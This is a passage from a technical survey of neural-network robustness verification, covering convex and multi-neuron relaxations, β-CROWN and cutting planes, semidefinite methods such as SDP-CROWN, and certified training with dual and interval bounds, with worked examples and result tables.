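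The difficulty is that the number of inequalities can be exponential in the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that a neuron with d non-zero weights has at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient of d and ⌈d/2⌉. For d = 10 that is 1,260, and for d = 100 it is about 5 × 10³⁰. But a verifier needs only the inequality most violated at the current point. To find it, the verifier sorts the inputs by how far each is along the range from its low end to its high end, adds them to I in that order, and stops just before ℓ(I) would become negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also show how to avoid the full sort, so the search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

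They built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them in a propagation method like Fast-Lin or DeepPoly, adapting its upper bounds to the problem. They report that FastC2V verified more than the full triangle LP on a public collection of test networks, with a modest increase in computation.

This is still called a single-neuron relaxation because each inequality involves only one ReLU output. It passes the barrier because it keeps the neuron's inputs as separate variables. Under an ℓ∞ ball, the box of inputs to the first layer is exactly the set the attacker controls. In later layers, the inputs depend on one another, and the box does not capture this dependence.

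### Constraints on groups of neurons

Another way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs of a layer together. Singh and colleagues introduced this in 2019 as k-ReLU, which jointly constrains the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons at a time.

In the two-neuron network, interval bounds let (y₁, y₂) range over a square with sides of 4ε. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ and y₁ − y₂ = 2x₂, and both lie between −2ε and 2ε. The reachable pairs therefore form the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2ε, which has half the square's area. Every point in it satisfies

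> ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) ≤ |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2ε,

so the joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε is valid and again gives the exact maximum.

A verifier has to choose which groups of neurons to use, because a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Considering only unstable neurons can also discard useful information. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on inputs between 0 and 1, written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Only the neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ is unstable, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation for every k and gives an upper bound of 1.5. Including the stable neuron that passes x₂ forward gives the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ and the exact maximum, 1.

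Mao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, so rewriting the network does not help here. The limits are milder for functions of one variable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be computed by some network for which the triangle and DeepPoly's lines both give exact bounds. Multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for all continuous piecewise-linear functions of one variable, using a single layer. The theorem on the maximum does not cover the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which bound the same ReLU by 1 − x₂ and so are also exact.

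### Why joint relaxations alone are not enough

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues prove that enlarging the group does not guarantee exact bounds. This holds even for an idealised relaxation that computes the smallest convex region for an entire layer, however long that takes.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer

> u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

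The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value on this set is 1. The point (1, 1), where the output is 0, is halfway between the ends of the spikes, so every convex region that contains the reachable set also contains this point. Constraints on later layers cannot remove it, because they do not relate it to the input. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

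Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem either. If each joint relaxation covers a fixed fraction of the layers, for any fraction below 100%, Mao and colleagues add layers that pass values through unchanged until no joint constraint spans both halves of the network. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh and propose calling the limit a universal convex barrier.

The barrier is a worst-case result, so it does not determine how loose a multi-neuron relaxation will be on a trained classifier. Mao and colleagues also show that for every ReLU network and input region there is an equivalent network on which the idealised relaxation is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires already knowing the range that verification is meant to compute.

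A more practical result concerns splitting the input region into pieces until the bounds are exact. The idealised relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than the triangle relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. It is exact on a piece if the piece's image stays a convex polytope after every layer, which can happen while some neurons are still unstable. With the triangle relaxation, branch and bound may have to split every unstable neuron. However, a verifier can stop before its bounds are exact, as soon as every bound on the margin is positive. Each idealised bound would also take far longer to compute.

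### Carrying splits as multipliers

Complete verifiers therefore combine relaxations with case splits. Each case of a split makes the neuron's ReLU linear but adds an inequality, y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0. Plain linear bound propagation loses this inequality because its last step minimises over the whole input ball.

Suppose the margin is z − y, with z = ReLU(y) and y = x₁ + x₂. Its true minimum is 0. In the off case z = 0, so the margin is −y, and its minimum over the ball is −2ε, at x₁ = x₂ = ε. But y is positive at that point, so the point belongs to the on case. Shrinking the box cannot exclude it, because each input on its own can still take any value between −ε and ε when y ≤ 0.

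β-CROWN attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the inequality. In the off case, βy is never positive, so adding it to the margin keeps the lower bound valid. The propagated expression becomes (β − 1)y, and β = 1 gives the exact minimum, 0. In the on case, the method subtracts βy instead. The extra term changes one coefficient in the backward pass, so the verifier can optimise β by gradient ascent together with the slopes α.

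The dual network shows why this works. After a split to the on case, y lies in [0, u] and the neuron contributes (ν − ν̂)y to the minimised quantity. The minimum is 0 for every ν ≥ ν̂, so the rule ν = ν̂ is stricter than necessary, and β is the difference ν − ν̂. In the off case, any ν ≤ 0 is allowed, and β is −ν. The iterative dual methods already allow this range of ν because they minimise over each neuron's interval. β-CROWN adds it to bound propagation.

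Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, β-CROWN with the best multipliers gives the exact value of the remaining linear program. The strong duality theorem of Salman and colleagues applies even when a split leaves a neuron only one possible value and the textbook condition for strong duality fails. β-CROWN with branch and bound is therefore a complete method.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that tightens a relaxation without excluding anything the verifier still has to check. A cut can involve any number of neurons in any layers, whereas a split constraint involves only one neuron. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a non-negative multiplier and adds the weighted inequality to the backward pass, as β-CROWN does with a split. It would add the joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε this way.

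Cuts often come from the mixed-integer formulation of the network, which gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

> z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, these inequalities are equivalent to the triangle relaxation. Cuts that combine the δ variables of several neurons can exclude fractional solutions that the triangle allows. GCP-CROWN takes such cuts from a general mixed-integer solver.

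BICCOS derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose that in the two-neuron network the true class has a constant score of 2.5ε and the rival scores z₁ + z₂. The LP bound of 3ε does not certify the input. If both neurons are on, the rival's score is 2x₁, which is at most 2ε, so that case is safe. The verifier can then require

> δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1

for the rest of the search. Since u = 2ε for both neurons, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε(δ₁ + δ₂) ≤ 2ε, and the three remaining cases need no separate treatment.

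This cut removes the real inputs that turn both neurons on, but the verifier has already proved them safe. A cut that involves fewer neurons is stronger because it rules out more combinations of neuron states. BICCOS therefore looks for splits that it can drop from a case without losing the proof.

The verifier α,β-CROWN includes all of these techniques, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report. For smaller networks, it also gives the mixed-integer formulation directly to a solver, with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. Branch-and-bound methods can use cuts that link several neurons, so Mao and colleagues overstate their claim that every existing method bounds its cases with single-neuron relaxations. Their own reference list includes a 2022 paper on branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations.

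### Splitting curved activations

GenBaB extends branch and bound to functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which have no on and off states, by splitting the range of a neuron's input y at a point s, so that y ≤ s in one case and y ≥ s in the other. Each case gets new bounding lines for its shorter range, and a β multiplier adds the inequality, including the constant s, to the bound.

On tanh over [−1, 2], CROWN's two lines allow outputs between about −0.20 and 0.05 at y = 0, where the true value is 0. Splitting the range at 0 leaves a convex curve on one side and a concave curve on the other, so a chord and a tangent enclose each more closely. On a short range, the largest distance between a smooth curve and its chord shrinks with the square of the range's length, so halving the range cuts this distance to about a quarter.

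A ReLU is naturally split at zero, which makes both cases exactly linear. With a curved activation, the verifier also has to choose the split point s, and some error remains after any finite number of splits. If the true margin is positive, fine enough splits can still prove that it is, but there may be too many cases to check in practice.

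## Whether semidefinite tightness can be had on larger networks

General-purpose solvers can handle the SDP relaxation only on small networks, because interior-point methods need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a small convolutional network with 10,000 activations would need roughly 10 petabytes. Later work either solves the same relaxation with far less memory or moves a small part of it into bound propagation.

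### Searching the dual without storing the matrix

As with the LP, a verifier can search for good dual multipliers instead of solving the SDP itself. Take the two-neuron network with ε = 1. To bound z₁ + z₂ from above, add the constraints of the SDP to it with weights, each written so that no real input makes the added term negative. With weight 1 on both ReLU equations and on x₁² ≤ 1, and weight ½ on x₂² ≤ 1, the sum is

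> z₁ + z₂ − z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) − z₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²).

Multiplying out shows that this equals

> 2.5 − ½(z₁ + z₂ − x₁ − 1)² − ½(x₁ − 1)² − ½(z₁ − z₂ − x₂)².

Squares are never negative, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5, which is already tighter than the LP's bound of 3. Lowering the weight on the ReLU equations to 1/√2 and adjusting the input weights to match gives the SDP's optimum, 1 + √2.

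For a large network, Dathathri and colleagues search for such weights numerically. They collect the N inputs and hidden neurons in a vector v and rescale it so that every entry lies between −1 and 1. For any multipliers on the constraints, the weighted sum is a quadratic function of v,

> c₀ + g·v + ½·vᵀHv.

Let M be the matrix with g in its first row and column, H in the rest and 0 in the corner. The conditions vᵢ² ≤ 1, and a trivial one for the constant 1, get multipliers κᵢ ≥ 0. If the matrix diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, the rival's lead is at most c₀ + ½Σκᵢ. If its smallest eigenvalue θ is negative, raising every κᵢ by −θ repairs the proof and loosens the bound:

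> rival's lead ≤ c₀ + ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1)·max(−θ, 0).

Raghunathan and colleagues used the same eigenvalue technique for networks with one hidden layer. The bound holds for any non-negative multipliers, but the factor N + 1 makes it sensitive to small negative eigenvalues. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 loosens the bound by 0.5.

Each gradient step on the multipliers needs the eigenvector for θ. The Lanczos algorithm estimates it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, so the program never has to store the matrix. Multiplying by H means differentiating a gradient, which takes about as much computation as two forward and backward passes through the network. Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of activations.

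A Lanczos estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is never below the true value, so a bound computed from it could be too low to be valid. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute every final bound from an exact eigendecomposition. On a convolutional network this takes about 5 minutes, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate, and it needs the whole matrix, so only the search has linear memory. For networks too large for even one exact decomposition, they suggest using known error bounds for Lanczos, which hold with high probability.

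### What the first-order solver certified

Dathathri and colleagues tested the solver on 500 images per network against ℓ∞ perturbations. None of the networks in the table was trained with a certified method. "Mixed" training averages the ordinary and adversarial losses. The smaller convolutional network has about 10,000 activations and the larger about 20,000.

| Network and training | Radius | PGD limit | First-order SDP | LP |
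|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layers of 200, 100 and 50, adversarial | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

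The abstract rounds the two results for the smaller convolutional network to rises from 1% to 88% and from 6% to 40%. Both results are on networks that no earlier SDP solver could have fitted in memory.

Some of the improvement over earlier SDP results comes from better pre-activation bounds. On the first network, the interior-point solver had certified 82% of images with bounds from interval arithmetic. The first-order solver certified 83.0% with the same kind of bounds and about 91% with CROWN's. It also came close to the true optimum of the relaxation. On ten images, its bound averaged 0.10 above the interior-point value, which was itself 0.80 above the value that PGD found. So on this network, most of the remaining gap to PGD's value comes from the relaxation.

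For the second network, Dathathri and colleagues also quote 34.4% verified accuracy for a mixed-integer solver, apparently misreading Salman and colleagues, who report 34.37% as the solver's upper bound on error. The solver therefore verified about 65.6% of the test set, and the SDP's lead is about 14 points instead of 45.

The bounds loosen at larger radii and on larger networks. For an MNIST network of the smaller convolutional type, trained and tested at radius 0.3, the solver certified 43.4% of 100 images, while 80.0% withstood PGD. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the SDP and PGD is 13 percentage points for the smaller network and 31 for the larger one. Dathathri and colleagues saw a wider gap still in preliminary experiments with bigger networks and concluded that new ideas are needed in either the relaxation or the optimisation.

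The solver is slow, but the problem fits in memory. On one GPU, an instance took up to 15 minutes on the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours on the convolutional ones, with as many as 150,000 gradient steps.

The semidefinite relaxation handles quadratic functions directly, so the same program can verify properties that an LP can't express without further relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues used it on the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network with about 10,000 activations that turns a short code into an image. They bounded the squared error of the image when the code changes. The SDP verified half of the test cases at a perturbation of about 0.5 standard deviations of the code, while interval arithmetic reached that rate only up to about 0.01.

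### Giving each neuron a short vector

The vectors that represent neurons in the SDP can have as many dimensions as the matrix P has rows, but far fewer are often enough. In the two-neuron network, the optimal vectors lie in one plane, so two coordinates each suffice. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) fixes a small number of coordinates r per vector and optimises them directly. Setting r = 1 gives the original problem, and setting r to the number of rows gives the full SDP. For 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, P has about 485,000 distinct entries, while ten coordinates per row give fewer than 10,000 variables.

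The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not enough to prove robustness. The proof comes from the multipliers that the solver returns with its solution. Every choice of r leads to the same dual problem, so Chiu and Zhang put the multipliers into the dual bound and subtract a penalty proportional to any negative eigenvalue, much as Dathathri and colleagues do. If no eigenvalue is negative, the solution is also optimal for the full SDP. Otherwise, the solver adds one more coordinate to every vector, uses the corresponding eigenvector to improve the solution, and continues from there.

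The optimal value of Chiu and Zhang's relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP's, as they say. But the bounds their method can certify are no tighter than the SDP's, because every certificate comes from the dual that the two relaxations share.

In their experiments, at most ten coordinates were enough to reduce the duality gap to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee may require on the order of √n coordinates for n neurons, and it also assumes that the solver never stops at the corner of a ReLU. In his earlier paper, Zhang tried a version with two coordinates on a small convolutional network. It took 15 to 60 minutes per instance, and he could confirm its answer only where the relaxation was exact.

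Chiu and Zhang tested three of the MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues had used to demonstrate the barrier, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attacker could perturb the image within an ℓ2 ball. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000. The low-rank SDP here also uses pre-activation bounds from the full LP.

| Training and ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | Full LP | CROWN |
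|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 | 45 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 248 | 11 | 1 |
| Wong-Kolter, 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 316 | 23 | 5 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 124 | 37 | 0 |

At the smallest radius, the SDP certified almost every image that PGD failed to attack on the adversarially trained network. At larger radii, the gap between the SDP and PGD grew to about a fifth of the PGD upper bound on the other two networks. The pre-activation bounds mattered most on the normally trained network, where removing them reduced the number of images the low-rank SDP certified from 381 to 187.

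The method took 38 to 218 seconds per image on a laptop, about 4 to 16 times as long as the full LP. Chiu and Zhang state a narrower range of 5 to 10 times. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds and might have certified more with a longer one.

The same group later ran the low-rank solver as a baseline for its 2025 method, *SDP-CROWN*. On another MNIST network of this shape, the solver took about 0.3 hours per image. It was too slow for the other eight networks in that comparison, the smallest of which has about 5,600 neurons, counting inputs and outputs.

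### Why a box fits an ℓ2 ball badly

CROWN certified 45 images and the SDP certified 762 in the first row of the table above. Part of that difference comes from how bound propagation treats the ℓ2 ball. Its last step handles the ball exactly by minimising a linear function of the input over it. But it chooses the two lines around each ReLU from that neuron's own interval, so the constants in those lines allow every neuron to reach its worst value at once. In effect, it builds the lines for a box that encloses the ball.

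The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the attacker can move. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so the first layer has no such mismatch.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Take f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + 1)/2, and

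> f(x) ≥ −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1.

On the disc the right-hand side falls to −1.71. It touches f at the corner (1, 1), where both are −2, but that corner is outside the disc. With the same slopes, the constant can rise from −1 to −1/√2, about −0.71:

> f(x) ≥ −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 0.71.

This line touches f at x₁ = x₂ = 0.71 and at x₁ = x₂ = −0.71. Its minimum on the disc is −√2, about −1.41, the exact minimum of f.

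### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN computes this better constant for a whole layer. Let y be the layer's vector of pre-activation values, and suppose that it stays within distance ρ of its clean value ŷ. For any weights c, any slopes g and any λ > 0, the theorem states that

> c·ReLU(y) ≥ g·y + t, with t = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)
>
> and φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λŷᵢ, gᵢ + λŷᵢ, 0}.

For given slopes, the best constant t is the minimum of c·ReLU(y) − g·y over the ball. The group relaxes this small problem to an SDP and reads t off its dual. Split each yᵢ into a positive part yᵢ⁺ and a negative part yᵢ⁻, both at least 0, with yᵢ = yᵢ⁺ − yᵢ⁻. Since ReLU(yᵢ) = yᵢ⁺, the objective becomes

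> Σ (cᵢ − gᵢ)yᵢ⁺ + gᵢyᵢ⁻.

At most one of yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ is non-zero, so their product is 0. The SDP gives each neuron a 3 × 3 positive semidefinite matrix with rows for 1, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ and a zero in the entry for that product. This zero splits the semidefinite condition into two conditions on 2 × 2 matrices. Only the ball constraint on the sum of the squares links different neurons.

The dual has one multiplier λ for the ball and one multiplier μᵢ for each neuron. Write aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λŷᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λŷᵢ. The dual maximises

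> −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + Σμᵢ)

over values that satisfy, for some sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ′ ≥ 0,

> λμᵢ ≥ (aᵢ − sᵢ)² and λμᵢ ≥ (bᵢ − sᵢ′)².

These two inequalities are the 2 × 2 conditions written as determinants. sᵢ can cancel a positive aᵢ but not a negative one, and the same holds for bᵢ. The smallest allowed μᵢ is therefore min{aᵢ, bᵢ, 0}²/λ = φᵢ²/λ, and substituting it gives t.

When the clean value ŷ is zero, the best λ gives t = −ρ‖φ‖₂, and the group proves that no larger constant is valid for those slopes. Ordinary bound propagation gives −ρ‖φ‖₁. The ratio ‖φ‖₁/‖φ‖₂ is √n when all the entries of φ have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero, so the method can improve the constant by at most a factor of √n here. In the disc example, φ = (−½, −½), so ‖φ‖₂ is about 0.71 and ‖φ‖₁ is 1.

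The method takes its slopes from α-CROWN and replaces only the constants. It adds one number, λ, per layer and optimises it along with the slopes.

The bound also improves on the two-neuron network. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is still 2ε, and each neuron's input ranges from −√2·ε to √2·ε. CROWN's lines give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2·ε, which is at most about 2.41ε. Since the pair (y₁, y₂) lies in a ball of radius √2·ε, the new constant is ε, and the bound becomes x₁ + ε ≤ 2ε, which is exact.

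For deeper networks, the group gives a small example in which the bound improves from −2 to −√2. This example is less convincing because the −2 comes from using interval arithmetic for the second layer. CROWN also reaches −√2 if it bounds that layer itself, using the ℓ2 norm.

### Tests on networks with up to 65,000 neurons

The group compared SDP-CROWN with bound propagation, branch and bound, and a plain Lipschitz bound on nine ReLU networks, using the first 200 test images. The Lipschitz bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch a vector, and subtracts ρ times the product from the clean margin. The table shows verified accuracy for six of the networks. Neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

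| Network | Neurons | ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% |
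| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% |

On the largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 47 for α-CROWN and 289 for β-CROWN, which had a 300-second limit. SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy on that network is 9 points below the accuracy under PGD attack. Neither interior-point solvers nor the low-rank method can run on a network of that size.

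The group could run the full SDP, through the low-rank solver, only on the smallest network. There it certified 53% of images, almost all of those that PGD failed to attack successfully, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%. The branch-and-bound verifiers certified 36% to 41%, but they took about three to five minutes per image and SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds. The group's own table therefore gives little support to its claim that its bounds approach those of computationally intensive SDP methods. SDP-CROWN uses only the constraint that each layer's values lie in a ball, whereas the full SDP keeps the products between neurons, both within a layer and across neighbouring layers.

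The choice of networks favours the method. To apply its theorem in a deep layer, the verifier needs a ball around that layer's clean values, and the group computes the radius as ρ times the product of the spectral norms of all the layers up to that point. If each of six layers could double a vector's length, the radius at the sixth would be 64ρ, and the new constant could easily be looser than the old one. The group therefore retrained every network with a penalty on its spectral norms, aiming for a Lipschitz constant of 1. This lowers accuracy. The fully connected MNIST network classifies 79% of clean images correctly, while the adversarially trained network of the same shape tested by Dathathri and colleagues reached 96.8%.

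The retraining also explains why the plain Lipschitz bound does so well. On the large MNIST network it certified 77% in about a second, only 2.5 points behind SDP-CROWN, or five images out of 200. On CIFAR-10, SDP-CROWN leads by 6 to 16.5 points in the rows above, too much to attribute to the small sample. The experiments don't test whether SDP-CROWN beats α-CROWN on networks with ordinary or adversarial training.

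The comparison also omits the first-order solver of Dathathri and colleagues. That solver accepts ℓ2 constraints on the input and had already run on convolutional networks about as large as CNN-A and CNN-B, although it took up to three hours per instance.

### ℓ∞ balls and other activations

All the SDP-CROWN experiments use ℓ2 balls, but the theorem also gives bounds for ℓ∞ balls. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √n·ε, and any line valid on the larger set is valid on the smaller one. For the two-neuron network with both inputs between −ε and ε, the enclosing ball has radius √2·ε, and (y₁, y₂) lies in a ball of radius 2ε. The theorem then gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2·ε ≤ (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε, which matches the full SDP and is tighter than the LP's 3ε.

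On Raghunathan and colleagues' random network, which has 784 inputs and 784 neurons, the same calculation bounds the sum of the outputs at about 31,000, at most about a tenth of the LP value. Both examples have a clean input of zero and only unstable neurons, which favours the ball.

On an image classifier the outcome is less clear. A ball around the box can only widen an individual neuron's range, and many neurons in such networks are stable, so their relaxations cannot be tightened. SDP-CROWN describes an extension in its appendix that uses the intervals and the ball together, with one more multiplier per neuron. Suitable multipliers recover either the interval constant or the ball constant, so the best multipliers give a bound at least as tight as either. The extension also replaces the ball with an ellipsoid, which fits better when a layer stretches some directions more than others.

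The splitting into positive and negative parts works only for ReLU. A shorter derivation of the constant does not depend on it. Inside the ball, the term (λ/2)(‖y − ŷ‖² − ρ²) is zero or negative, so adding it to the objective can only lower the minimum. What remains separates into one problem per neuron, which for an activation h is to minimise

> cᵢh(yᵢ) − gᵢyᵢ + (λ/2)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

over a single number. For ReLU the solution gives the theorem's formula. For sigmoid or tanh, a verifier would have to bound the one-dimensional minimum numerically, as Dvijotham and colleagues do in their dual when no formula exists. The first-order solver needs no new derivation for these functions, because it accepts any activation that quadratic constraints can describe, including those of Fazlyab and colleagues. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on ReLU classifiers, so how tight its bounds are for smooth activations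 on networks of this size remains to be measured.

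## Whether a network must be trained for the method that certifies it

A developer who wants certificates can train the network to make a bound that is fast to compute tight, or train only for accuracy and resistance to attacks and use a stronger certifier afterward. Training for the bound makes proofs fast but lowers accuracy. Certifying a network without such training avoids that loss and is the only option for someone who receives a finished network, but it requires a relaxation that stays tight on weights that were not trained for it.

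### Three MNIST networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested both approaches in their 2018 paper on the multi-layer SDP. They ran each certificate on three MNIST networks, using the same 1,000 random test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The gradient-trained network has one hidden layer of 500 units, and its training loss included the same group's earlier gradient-based SDP bound. The LP-trained network has the same size, and Wong and Kolter had trained it to minimise their dual bound. The adversarially trained network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained on PGD examples of radius 0.3, without a certifier.

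The table gives the error that the PGD attack achieved and, for each certificate, the share of images left uncertified.

| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | one hidden layer only |

The LP and the gradient bound were each useful only on the network trained to minimise them. The SDP gave a useful bound on all three networks, though none was trained with it, and it outperformed the gradient bound and the LP even on their own networks. Its lead was 15 points on the gradient-trained network but only 2 points, about 20 images, on the LP-trained network.

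The LP's slack comes from its triangle relaxation of unstable neurons, the hidden units that perturbations within the ball can switch on or off. For a typical input, about 20% of the 500 hidden units are unstable in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the gradient-trained network. The gradient bound is loose on a network whose gradient is small only near real images, because the bound covers the whole input space.

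Another reason for the LP's 100% on the adversarially trained network is that it computes its pre-activation bounds with interval arithmetic, which is loose beyond the first hidden layer.

For the adversarially trained network, the true error is between 9% and 18%. Some of the uncertified images may really be vulnerable, because their average margin after the PGD attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified ones.

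The SDP takes about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5, so one machine processing the 1,000 images one at a time would need about 17 days with the SDP and three and a half with the LP.

Exact solvers can also certify networks that were not trained for them. Raghunathan and colleagues report that a mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and Tedrake had a certified error of 30% on the gradient-trained network, worse than the SDP's 20%, presumably because the solver ran out of time on some images. But on a convolutional network with adversarial training, its certified error was 7.2%.

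### Turning a bound into a training loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the true class's margin mᵣ over each rival r:

> loss = log(1 + Σᵣ exp(−mᵣ)).

The loss falls when any margin grows. Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, therefore replace each margin with its dual lower bound Jᵣ, and the result is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball:

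> max over the ball of log(1 + Σᵣ exp(−mᵣ(x))) ≤ log(1 + Σᵣ exp(−Jᵣ)).

Training minimises the right-hand side. If it is below log 2 (about 0.69) for an image, every Jᵣ is positive and the network is certified on that image. The inequality can be loose even when each Jᵣ is exact, because the scores of two wrong classes may come closest to overtaking the true class's score at different inputs.

Gradient descent can then act on every term of J, including the pre-activation bounds. It can raise the clean margin or shrink ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁, which accounts for the attacker's change to the input. It can also shrink an unstable neuron's penalty |l|·ν by giving the neuron less weight or by making it stable. This stabilizing effect probably explains why the LP-trained network has so few unstable neurons.

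On MNIST at radius 0.1, a small convolutional network trained this way had a certified error of 5.82%, close to its 4.11% error under PGD attack. Its clean error was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But PGD raised the ordinarily trained network's error to 81.68%, and the dual bound certified nothing. Raghunathan and colleagues had proved a certified error of 35% with their gradient bound. Much of the improvement on that figure comes from the convolutional architecture, since Wong and Kolter's one-hidden-layer network has a certified error of 22% with the LP.

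Clean accuracy fell more on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the clean error rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the certified error was 34.53%. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, which Wong and Kolter estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Training on intervals

Interval arithmetic needs far less computation, but its bounds are usually too loose to certify anything about deep networks trained in the ordinary way. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues made the bounds useful by training networks on them, a method now called interval bound propagation (IBP). The loss has the same form as above, with interval bounds on the margins in place of Jᵣ.

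*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how researchers keep IBP training stable. Training can start with a few epochs on the ordinary loss. The perturbation radius then grows gradually from 0 to its final value, while a weight κ shifts the loss from clean accuracy towards the interval bound. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule by using batch normalisation, smaller initial weights and a regulariser.

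A variant of the two-neuron network shows how training on intervals changes the weights. Its second neuron is z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂), where w lies between 0 and 1, and w = 1 gives the original network. The rival's score is z₁ + z₂, so a smaller upper bound on that sum means a lower loss.

| Maximum of z₁ + z₂ | w = 1 | any w in [0, 1] | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound | 4ε | (3 + w)ε | 3ε |
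| Fast-Lin and CROWN bound | 3ε | 3ε | 3ε |
| True value | 2ε | (3 − w)ε | 3ε |

Gradient descent on the interval bound moves w to 0, where the bound is exact. This lowers the bound from 4ε to 3ε but raises the true maximum from 2ε to 3ε, so the network becomes easier to certify but less robust. Intervals are loose when an input affects the output through paths of opposite sign, as x₂ does here. Training on the interval bound removes such paths, so the network can no longer represent functions that need them. The linear bound is the same for every w, so training on it would not change w.

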